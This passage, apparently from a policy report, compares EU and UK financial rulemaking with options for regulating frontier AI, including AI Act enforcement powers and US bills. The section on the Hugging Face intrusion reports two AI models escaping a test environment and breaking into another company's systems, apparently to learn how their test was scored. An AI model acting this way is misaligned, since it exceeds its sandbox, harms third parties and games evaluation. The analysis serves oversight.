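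From 30 April 2020, companies that run financial benchmarks, such as share indices, had to disclose how these took account of environmental and social factors, but the delegated acts explaining how were not ready. ESMA described the problem on 27 April and issued the first such letter two days later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA issues no action letter on the new ESG disclosure requirements* (2020). ESMA's (2020) minutes show that its board discussed what counted as exceptional and whether an ordinary statement might do instead. When ESMA (2020) announced the letter, it also pressed the Commission to adopt the missing acts promptly. The Commission adopted them on 17 July, and the Parliament and the Council then had three months to object, as Naeem and Banfield report in *EU – Delegated Acts under the Low Carbon Benchmarks Regulation*.

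The letter could not lift the duty. In the letter, as quoted by ISDA, ESMA admitted that neither it nor the national authorities had "any power to allow the disapplication of applicable Union law". A benchmark company that waited for the delegated acts was still breaking the law, even if its supervisor was unlikely to act.

ESMA can also issue a public statement giving enforcement of a rule lower priority, as it did with the best-execution reports. It issued another such statement in December 2025, two weeks before firms became subject to a new duty to report on derivatives they clear outside the EU. ESMA said it expected the first reports only in the 2026 cycle, once the Level 2 measures were in place.

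ESMA can also use a statement to put a draft into use before it becomes law. In April 2025, it sent the Commission a template for certain dealers to use when notifying their authorities of their activities. CMS's *Second ESMA Public Statement on the Application of the MiFID II* reports that the Commission has postponed adopting the template until at least October 2027, but that ESMA invites firms to use the draft in the meantime.

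In December 2025, the European Commission proposed also allowing no-action letters when a temporary exemption runs out before its permanent replacement is ready, or when market developments make compliance disproportionately burdensome. The ESMA Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group (2026) supports a broader power. ISDA welcomes the additions but says the main weakness would remain, because ESMA still could not suspend the law. ISDA wants the Commission to be able to suspend a statutory duty for a limited time, as it already can with the duty to clear certain derivatives.

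ISDA's solution would probably suit AI better than a no-action letter. If every new model passed a test required by a technical standard, the Commission could quickly suspend the requirement while experts wrote a replacement. Firms could then lawfully stop running the test. The suspension would have to cover every developer, since a private promise not to enforce a rule against one of a handful of companies could easily become a favour. Neither a suspension nor a no-action letter can add a safeguard, so they help only when the existing rule is the problem.

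### The UK's move to a regulator's rulebook

When the UK left the EU, it kept the EU's technical standards as domestic law and let its own regulators amend them. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can also repeal the inherited EU law in stages, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write replacement rules in its own rulebook.

The FCA can change its rules even when there is no emergency. It must normally consult the public and publish a cost-benefit analysis, but it can skip the consultation if the delay would harm consumers. Parliament sets the FCA's objectives and its committees can question the regulator, but Parliament does not vote on each new rule.

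The FCA could abolish the best-execution reports on its own partly because the UK had put much of MiFID II in the FCA's rulebook, so the FCA could often change a duty and its details together. The same is broadly true of algorithmic trading. The UK inherited RTS 6, and the FCA can revise the standard's testing rules or yearly self-assessment after one consultation. ESMA recommended changes to both in 2021 but still has to wait for the Commission to amend the EU version.

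*Meroni* makes it hard for the EU to copy this arrangement by giving ESMA the same freedom. For frontier AI, where the Commission is the supervisor, the obstacle is Article 290, which requires that the Parliament and the Council be able to object to a delegated act or revoke the power to adopt one. An AI statute could still borrow part of the British approach by leaving more of the duties that are likely to change to Level 2, so that the Commission could amend a duty and its details together.

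The disadvantage is that the FCA writes, interprets and enforces the rules. No other institution has to approve a rule before it binds firms, so a rule the FCA has misjudged can take effect without outside approval.

### What the AI Office can do under Articles 91 to 93

The AI Office can use Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act without changing any rule, because they apply existing duties to a particular developer. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, as Gao (2026) reports in *EU AI supervision enters the "substantive enforcement" phase*, a Chinese-language article for the business news outlet Yicai.

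Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It sets the deadline and does not have to show that the provider has broken a rule. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can fine a provider merely for refusing.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the panel of independent scientists. The Commission must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then use its own staff or outside experts for the evaluation, with the access to the model that the July 2026 implementing act provides.

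Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before requiring a provider to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have carried out an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article does not repeat that condition for the more drastic step of withdrawing a model. It requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, although a court would surely expect strong evidence.

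The AI Office may begin with a dialogue. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding, which may be the quickest route when the provider agrees there is a problem. If the provider disagrees, the speed depends largely on how soon the Commission can gather evidence. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

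### Scheduled reviews of definitions in California

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires regular reviews to keep its definitions current. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers.

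The department must consider whether a company can tell, before training a model, whether the law will apply, and how easily outsiders can check. It must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. But it can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature has to pass a new law to make them.

The review is therefore slower than the other devices, but it makes the question harder for officials to put off. The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself but has been slow to decide. Combining the two would work better. The Commission would keep its power to change the threshold, and the statute would require it to publish a reasoned decision every year, even if it left the threshold unchanged.

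### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In the second half of July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan called it the first documented case of its kind. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to find out how the test was scored.

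The AI Office's powers took effect less than two weeks later. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, as Gao reports.

The table assumes that each device had been available for frontier AI at the time.

| Device | Before the intrusion | After it |
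|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban | Ban a risky kind of test, if the regulator knew about it | Pause similar tests at every developer |
| No-action letter | Nothing | Little, unless a rule hindered the response |
| Regulator's own rulebook | Keep the rules on isolating tests up to date | Tighten those rules within months |
| Article 91 | Ask how OpenAI isolated its tests | Obtain records by a set deadline |
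| Article 92 | Evaluate the models for this behaviour | Check whether OpenAI's changes worked |
| Article 93 | Require better safeguards, if an evaluation justified them | Require safeguards, or restrict the models in the EU |
| Yearly review of definitions | Nothing, since OpenAI was large enough to be covered | Little |

Article 91 would probably have been the most useful. A request for information takes little time to write, and the AI Office would have learned from the answers whether it needed to do more. It could also have asked other developers how they isolated similar tests. But before the intrusion, officials had less reason to think of asking about test environments, because nothing like it had happened.

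Article 93 is an indirect way to regulate a developer's internal testing. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would protect customers there, but it would not stop a company in California from testing the model on its own computers. The Commission could threaten withdrawal to get better safeguards for those tests, which might well work because the EU is a large market. A temporary ban on a type of testing would have a similar problem with developers outside the EU.

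A duty to report would have answered Benifei's complaint better than any of the powers to intervene. Article 55 already required providers to report serious incidents, although the AI Office could not yet fine them. Whether the duty covered this case is debatable. The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, and an intrusion into a software platform does not clearly fit any of these. Guidance could make clear that developers should report any case in which a model leaves its test environment and reaches someone else's systems, even if it does little damage. If the definition is too narrow to allow this, legislators would have to change it.

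The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on the models, and for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the risks providers must address include cybersecurity and loss of human control, so an insider who saw poorly isolated tests would have grounds to report them.

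### The price of speed

ESMA took evidence on its 2018 measures for only 18 days, whereas it consulted three times on the first MiFID II standards. It still received thousands of responses. Many individuals objected that the leverage limits were too low, while consumer groups supported the measures and some wanted to ban CFDs for retail clients. ESMA went ahead with the limits. A short consultation can show officials where people disagree, but it leaves less time to find mistakes, such as a risk warning that does not fit in an advertisement.

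Firms also get less certainty. Some issuers of exchange-traded products received conflicting legal advice on whether the binary options ban covered them, and so treated similar products differently. They asked ESMA to give examples of what a future ban would not cover, and ESMA welcomed the idea. An AI regulator that banned a type of testing would need to give similar examples, or cautious developers might stop harmless safety research.

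Fast powers rely heavily on the regulator's judgement about what counts as a "significant" or "serious" danger. For product bans, a delegated act requires ESMA to consider factors such as how complex and how new the product is, and investor losses are easy to count. The evidence about a frontier model, however, may consist of a few worrying test results that experts interpret differently, and a mistaken order to withdraw the model could cost its developer a great deal.

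Under MiFIR, ESMA directly supervises some companies that publish or report trading data. It must normally hear a company before ordering it to end an infringement. If it has to act urgently to prevent significant and imminent damage to the financial system, it may make an interim decision first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. The same safeguard would suit an urgent order to restrict an AI model.

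An order restricting an AI model should expire unless the regulator renews it and explains why. ESMA objected to short terms for product bans because a harmful financial product is unlikely to become safe within six months. An AI developer may have replaced the model or its safeguards by then, so a six-month limit makes more sense for AI than for financial products such as binary options.

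## Dividing frontier AI requirements among the levels

Most rules on frontier AI will not concern emergencies, so legislators still have to decide which part of each requirement belongs in the statute and who should write the rest. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published guide to that decision. It was written for policymakers in any country, mostly by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

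### A framework for choosing the amount of detail

Schuett and colleagues place each requirement on a scale that runs from a broad principle, such as a duty to make frontier AI safe and secure, to a rule that prescribes exactly how to test a model. One law can contain both, for example by specifying exactly what developers must report but stating only in general terms how they must test.

The framework has three levels: legislation, regulation by an executive body, and voluntary standards. In the EU, the second level consists of delegated and implementing acts. Each level normally adds detail to the one above it.

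Policymakers first decide how detailed a requirement should be. More detail makes sense if experts understand the risk or know what behaviour would reduce it, if firms badly need legal certainty, or if firms' interests conflict with the public's. Policymakers then choose who should write the detail by comparing how much each body knows, how quickly it can update a text, whether its interests fit the purpose of the law, and how well the body above can oversee it.

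These considerations can conflict. A private standards body may know more about a test than the regulator does, but Schuett and colleagues would leave more of the work to the regulator if industry dominated the standards body.

Schuett and colleagues deliberately set aside how binding a text is, and their framework has no level for supervisory guidance, though both matter a great deal under MiFID II. They acknowledge that they did not analyse the full hierarchy of EU law. Adding supervisory guidance would change some of their answers. For example, they recommend giving requirements that need frequent updates to whoever can update them most easily, which in the EU is more likely to be the AI Office, through its guidance, than a standards body.

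### What the framework implies for particular practices

Schuett and colleagues applied their questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. They stress that they are quite uncertain where each one belongs. The table shows five of the nine.

| Practice | Amount of detail for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company policy that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities | Little | Experts disagree about which safeguards are enough |
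| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Little, even in voluntary standards | The methods are new, and developers know best how to get full performance from their own models |
| Reporting information about models | A lot | Regulators know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security, including protection of model weights | A moderate amount | National security experts know the attackers, but defences specific to AI are new |
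| Preventing misuse | Little | Techniques change, though a standard could set a goal such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) |

The AI Act divides binding powers in a similar way, giving the Commission ordinary powers over documentation but not over testing. Schuett and colleagues' reasoning suggests that this gap was sensible in 2024, when nobody could have written a good binding rule on testing.

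This argument for detailed reporting rules shows that a regulator could write them, but not that anyone would use the reports. ESMA knew exactly what to ask for in the best-execution reports, but hardly anyone read them.

### Principles first, more rules later

Schuett and colleagues advise policymakers to begin mostly with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulator's capacity. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. The regulator might even station staff permanently in developers' offices, and independent evaluators would check developers' claims. As good practices emerge and regulators learn more, the law should probably contain more rules.

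American nuclear regulation went the other way, starting with specific requirements for power plants. These did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and critics still considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulator moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators initially knew more than industry because the US military had developed the technology, whereas in AI the companies know more. It may therefore be reasonable to start from rules in nuclear power and from principles in AI.

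The advice depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong. These assumptions can be roughly checked against two years of events.

| Assumption in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly | Still true |
| Many safety practices are new | True of tests, less true of company procedures |
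| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly true, but outsiders have built important tests |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Still true of expertise, less so of information |
| Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules | Largely untested |
| Developers can cope with uncertain rules | True of the largest, doubtful for others |

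The intrusion into Hugging Face supports the first assumption. Few regulators listing dangers in 2024 would have described in detail how developers should isolate their own tests.

Company procedures have changed the most. The Code of Practice now sets out many of them, and three American states require developers to have safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026. Lawmakers could now write a fairly exact rule about who in a company must approve a release. An equally exact rule about tests would be harder to write, since METR had to replace its own tests twice in under two years.

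METR, a non-profit, produced one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, which also qualifies the claim that developers are best placed to innovate. But OpenAI found the settings that tripled its model's score on ARC-AGI-3. This fits Schuett and colleagues' argument that a developer is usually best at bringing out what its own model can do.

In September 2026 ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups told the leaders of the US Senate in a letter that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked that the government, not AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The signatories campaign for stricter rules, so their letter is weak evidence of how companies behave in general. The same distrust of companies can also lead to opposite advice. Schuett and colleagues thought that bad incentives could favour rules,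 because companies may interpret a principle to suit themselves, or principles, because companies may exploit the wording of a rule. MiFID II uses both rules and principles.

The most important open question is whether regulators can judge a safety case better than they can write a rule. The Commission has had the power to make such judgements only since August 2026, and the AI Office's dialogues with developers are private, so outsiders cannot yet see how well it judges. The assumption that regulators are better at judging is plausible for company procedures but less so for tests, because an official who cannot design a good test may not notice the flaws in a bad one.

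Whether the last assumption holds depends on which companies are covered. Schuett and colleagues had in mind a handful of companies with millions of customers and ample money for lawyers. The EU's compute threshold may soon cover tens of models, some from much smaller developers. Even rich companies may object if they cannot find out what a regulator wants. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using criteria it has not specified. Oversight by principle can turn into this when the regulator publishes neither guidance nor reasons.

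### Similar proposals

Others have divided AI rules into layers. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) puts laws and policies at the top, with certification and more detailed standards and procedures below them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends keeping most thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats out of primary legislation and leaving them to authorities with enough resources. *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, a working paper for the OECD, finds that governments increasingly set the objectives and let private actors choose the means under public oversight.

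No one appears to have proposed a Lamfalussy-style structure for frontier AI, so the comparison has to draw on separate work on financial law and AI policy. The Tony Blair Institute comes closest on the split between statute and technical detail. But Lamfalussy's structure also lets elected politicians veto the binding detail and has a separate layer of guidance beneath it.

### An illustration: testing for dangerous capabilities before release

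The example below applies the levels to one requirement. Its wording and numbers are invented. It covers only weapons that could kill large numbers of people, though a real law would cover other dangers too.

| Level | Text | Who may change it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: statute | A developer must not deploy a frontier model in a form that would give a person without specialist training substantial help in making a weapon of mass destruction. It must test for this before deployment. | Parliament and Council | Rarely, with a review every five years |
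| 2: binding minimum | Test the model with its safeguards switched off, using tools and settings at least as good as any the developer uses or sells. Have an outside evaluator repeat part of the work. Do not rely on a test on which the model's true score may be above 80%. | Commission, subject to objection by Parliament or Council | A published decision every year on whether to amend |
| 3: guidance | Use one of the listed tests, run as described, or explain why another is at least as good. | AI Office | A check every three months, and a revision whenever a test wears out |

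The statute settles the main policy choice by prohibiting help to people without training and leaving help to experts for other rules. Some legislators would surely dispute that choice, and they would have to do so openly, in a vote on the statute. "Substantial" remains vague, but the guidance could give it a practical meaning. For example, an evaluator could give two groups of volunteers a harmless task that needs similar skills, let only one group use the model, and compare the results.

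Under the statute, a developer could still deploy a model that had the dangerous knowledge if its safeguards reliably stopped it from giving the help. The binding minimum therefore requires a test without safeguards, to show how much depends on them. The developer then has to test the safeguards as well.

The binding minimum does not name any test. Its rule on settings would address the problem that ARC-AGI-3 exposed by barring a developer from selling customers a version with better tools than the version it had tested. The required settings would also improve automatically whenever the developer's products do.

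#### When a test stops working

A low score on a good test can be evidence that a model offers little help, but a nearly perfect score shows only that the test was too easy to measure the model. Developers can use the 80% limit to tell when a test has reached that point. A score of 79% does not mean that a model is safe, and the guidance would have to explain how to interpret scores below the limit.

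Since a test contains a limited number of questions, the developer should use the upper end of the margin of error. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the upper end of the usual 95% interval is about

*p* + 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

On a 200-question test, the confidence interval for a score of 73% has an upper end of about 79%, so the developer may still rely on the test. For a score of 74%, the upper end is just over 80%, so the developer may not. On a 1,000-question test, the developer may rely on scores up to 77%. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to use longer tests, which measure more precisely.

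Suppose that the guidance lists a test of 200 questions. In spring, a developer's model scores 60% and the test counts. In autumn, its next model scores 91%. The following would then happen:

1. The developer tells the AI Office that it can no longer rely on the test.
2. It either runs a harder test and explains why that test is adequate, or treats the model as having the dangerous capability and adds the safeguards that this requires.
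3. If it chooses a harder test, the AI Office repeats part of it.
4. If the harder test is sound, the AI Office adds it to the guidance for other developers to use, and removes the old one for models at that level.

Nobody has to amend the statute or the binding minimum. If the binding minimum had named the old test, the Commission would have had to start a slow revision.

The weakest point is the period between one test failing and the next becoming available. In this example, the developer must assume during that period that the model is dangerous until it can show otherwise. This gives companies a reason to pay for harder tests in advance. It may also delay a harmless model, since a model can do very well on a test and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. That delay seems acceptable when the risk is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but it would be excessive for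 most of what AI models do.

A developer might test its model badly to keep the score down. The outside evaluator and the rule on settings make this harder, though a developer could still hide a technique it had not yet used in a product. Training on the test questions would cause the opposite error, a high score without the underlying ability. The AI Office could keep some questions secret to detect this.

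Schuett and colleagues would probably find parts of the binding minimum premature. They recommend leaving the details of testing open at every level, and they warn against too much detail even in voluntary standards. They do suggest a slightly more specific version, in which the law states what kinds of capability developers must test for, involves independent evaluators and requires the results to influence release decisions. The rules on settings and on the 80% limit go further. The argument for them is that both describe what makes any test informative, so they should outlast the tests themselves.

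The EU could adopt only part of the arrangement under existing law. The AI Office could put most of the testing advice into guidance now, but the binding minimum would need a new empowerment, and the statute would have to state how much help is too much.

### Where American proposals put the binding detail

The US Congress has three main proposals for regulating frontier AI before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They and ARI's blueprint differ over who would decide exactly what a developer has to do.

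| Proposal | Where the binding detail would be | Who would test or check |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Largely in the approval or refusal of each model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Safety standards that the government sets | Government evaluators inside the companies |
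| ARI's blueprint | Standards that the regulator updates on a fixed cycle, for dangers listed in the statute | The government, with accredited private verifiers possibly joining later |

The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties depending on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its first supporters, has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three bills. Without a binding standard, an auditor can check whether a company does what it promised, but has little basis for objecting if the promise was too weak. The AI Office has much the same problem with Article 55.

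Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could adapt quickly, because it could apply the newest test in each decision without first amending a rule. But a developer might learn what the regulator wanted only after it had trained the model, and two developers might get different treatment. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help with both problems, because later applicants could use them as a kind of guidance.

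The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to a MiFID II technical standard because it would require models to meet binding safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. ESMA could not put such a power in a technical standard, because in the EU this would be a policy choice for legislators.

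Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the latest growth rate METR has estimated, the length of software tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, so during those 18 months the government could stop a company's work before publishing detailed standards for it. The EU used the opposite order, applying duties to frontier models a year before the AI Office could enforce them.

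#### ARI's blueprint

ARI divides the work much as Lamfalussy did. The statute would list five areas of danger: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act outside human control. The regulator could add areas but not remove any. It would set binding minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle, drawing on companies' practices, government analysis and independent research. Companies could contribute to the standards but not write them.

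Below these standards, each developer would publish its own safety framework. The framework would have to explain how the developer tests for each danger, why those tests are good enough, and what result would make the developer act. These frameworks would fill part of the role of guidance in the illustration above. A company could adopt a better test without waiting for an official list, and examiners would judge whether its framework met the minimum. However, companies might use different tests, which would make their models harder to compare.

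The fixed cycle would stop the regulator from leaving an old standard in place, as happened with RTS 6. The blueprint doesn't specify the cycle's length, which matters because even with a two-year cycle, the regulator would still need guidance or emergency powers for anything that changed in between. ARI accepts that standards may sometimes be too slow, and the emergency orders it proposes would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

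Under the blueprint, minimum standards could never fall below the level already set. This would protect them from lobbying and changes of government, but it could also preserve mistakes. ARI tries to avoid this by letting the regulator relax a technical standard if the public's margin of safety does not shrink. A regulator could therefore drop a test that every model passes, but only after persuading people that doing so would make nobody less safe.

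Two other features compare well with European law. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it as it became less accurate, whereas the Commission has put off that decision. A company that met the standards would gain no immunity, and no presumption in its favour if sued, so an outdated standard would do less harm than a harmonised standard could under the AI Act. The whole law would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force legislators to reconsider the parts that only they could change.

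### Where finance is a poor guide

ARI borrows openly from American financial regulation. Its quarterly reports on automated AI research are modeled on the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and its standing teams of examiners are modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The case for borrowing these practices depends on how similar AI is to finance.

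Paech and Cohen (2026) examined that question for the OECD in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, using case studies from the 2008 financial crisis and the later growth of digital finance. They found the two fields substantially similar in that companies know more than supervisors, innovation outpaces the rules, and risk can spread between companies before anyone notices. But in the digital economy, technology changes faster, algorithms are harder to inspect, companies work across several sectors at once, and early choices become hard to reverse sooner.

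#### A shared goal

After 2008, financial supervisors at least agreed that they wanted stability. Paech argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that digital regulation has no such common goal, because governments disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. Better technical standards cannot settle those disagreements, so the levels depend on legislators settling them first in the statute.

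The objection applies less to frontier AI than to the digital economy as a whole. Hardly any government wants AI to help terrorists make weapons, so a statute limited to catastrophic harm could have a fairly clear aim. Governments still disagree about how likely the harm is and how much innovation they would give up to prevent it. Manipulation is harder because people who agree that it is wrong may disagree about which political messages are manipulative. The levels should therefore work better for weapons tests than for rules on persuasion.

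Paech may also overstate how united finance is. MiFID II has to protect investors as well as keep markets orderly, and the dispute over whether ESMA should consider competitiveness shows that its aims are still unsettled.

#### Data

Securities regulators can measure many of the harms they worry about, such as clients' losses on contracts for difference (CFDs). Firms report their trades to supervisors, who can compare this year's figures with last year's. No similar record exists of how often AI models have nearly helped someone make a weapon. AI supervisors have to rely mainly on tests, which may not predict what happens after release.

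Financial regulators had to build up their data, however. Paech describes a shadow-banking sector of about $60 trillion that did much of what banks do and that regulators could barely see before 2008. Reforms after the crisis forced companies to disclose much more about derivatives. Paech advises creating the reporting duties before a crisis. For frontier AI, that would mean collecting reports of near misses as well as accidents, in a form that allows comparison between companies. ARI's quarterly reports would provide part of this. For example, each company would state what share of its computing power goes to autonomous research work and how much of the output a person checks.

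The best-execution reports mostly lacked an intended reader, but such reports would be written for the regulator. They could still go unread if the regulator had too few staff to analyse them.

#### Experienced supervisors

ESMA had 358 staff in 2024, while the AI Office's evaluation unit reportedly had 36 in the summer of 2026. The figures are not directly comparable. ESMA's remit covers all EU securities markets, but national authorities with their own staff supervise most firms. The evaluation unit is only one part of the AI Office and deals with far fewer companies.

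A rough estimate of their work is more useful than the ratio. Suppose that ten developers each release six models a year, as in the earlier comparison of rules and principles, and that a proper evaluation takes five people four weeks.

| | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations per year | 60 | 180 |
| Person-weeks needed | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Person-weeks available from 36 staff, at 44 weeks each | 1,584 | 1,584 |
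| Share of the unit's time | 76% | 227% |

With ten developers, the unit could just about evaluate every model, but it would have little time left to investigate incidents or update its guidance. With thirty, it could evaluate fewer than half of the models. The AI Office would not have to test every release, so these figures are an upper estimate of the workload for a given number of developers. They show why extending the stricter duties to many more companies could weaken supervision of the most capable models.

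ARI expects the shortage to be more of volume than of competence. ARI would begin with government examiners and add accredited private verifiers only in areas with enough good ones. The government would still do some examinations in every area. To limit conflicts of interest, developers would pay verifiers through a regulator-run fund, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

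ARI may be too confident about regulators' competence. Schuett and colleagues note that AI companies can pay researchers much higher salaries and give them unrestricted access to the models. Financial supervisors also compete with rich employers, but European securities regulators had been working on common standards since 1997, well before ESMA existed, and could draw on people who had inspected firms for decades. Nobody has supervised frontier AI for that long. Early guidance is therefore likely to contain mistakes, which is a reason to keep methods in a text that the AI Office can correct quickly.

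Paech concludes that where the reforms after 2008 worked, they did so because governments paid for new data systems and skilled supervisors. He expects the digital economy to need at least as much money. The arrangement illustrated above would also need funding. The statute and binding minimum would cost little to run once written, but checking the list of tests every three months would require permanent staff who can tell when a test has stopped working.
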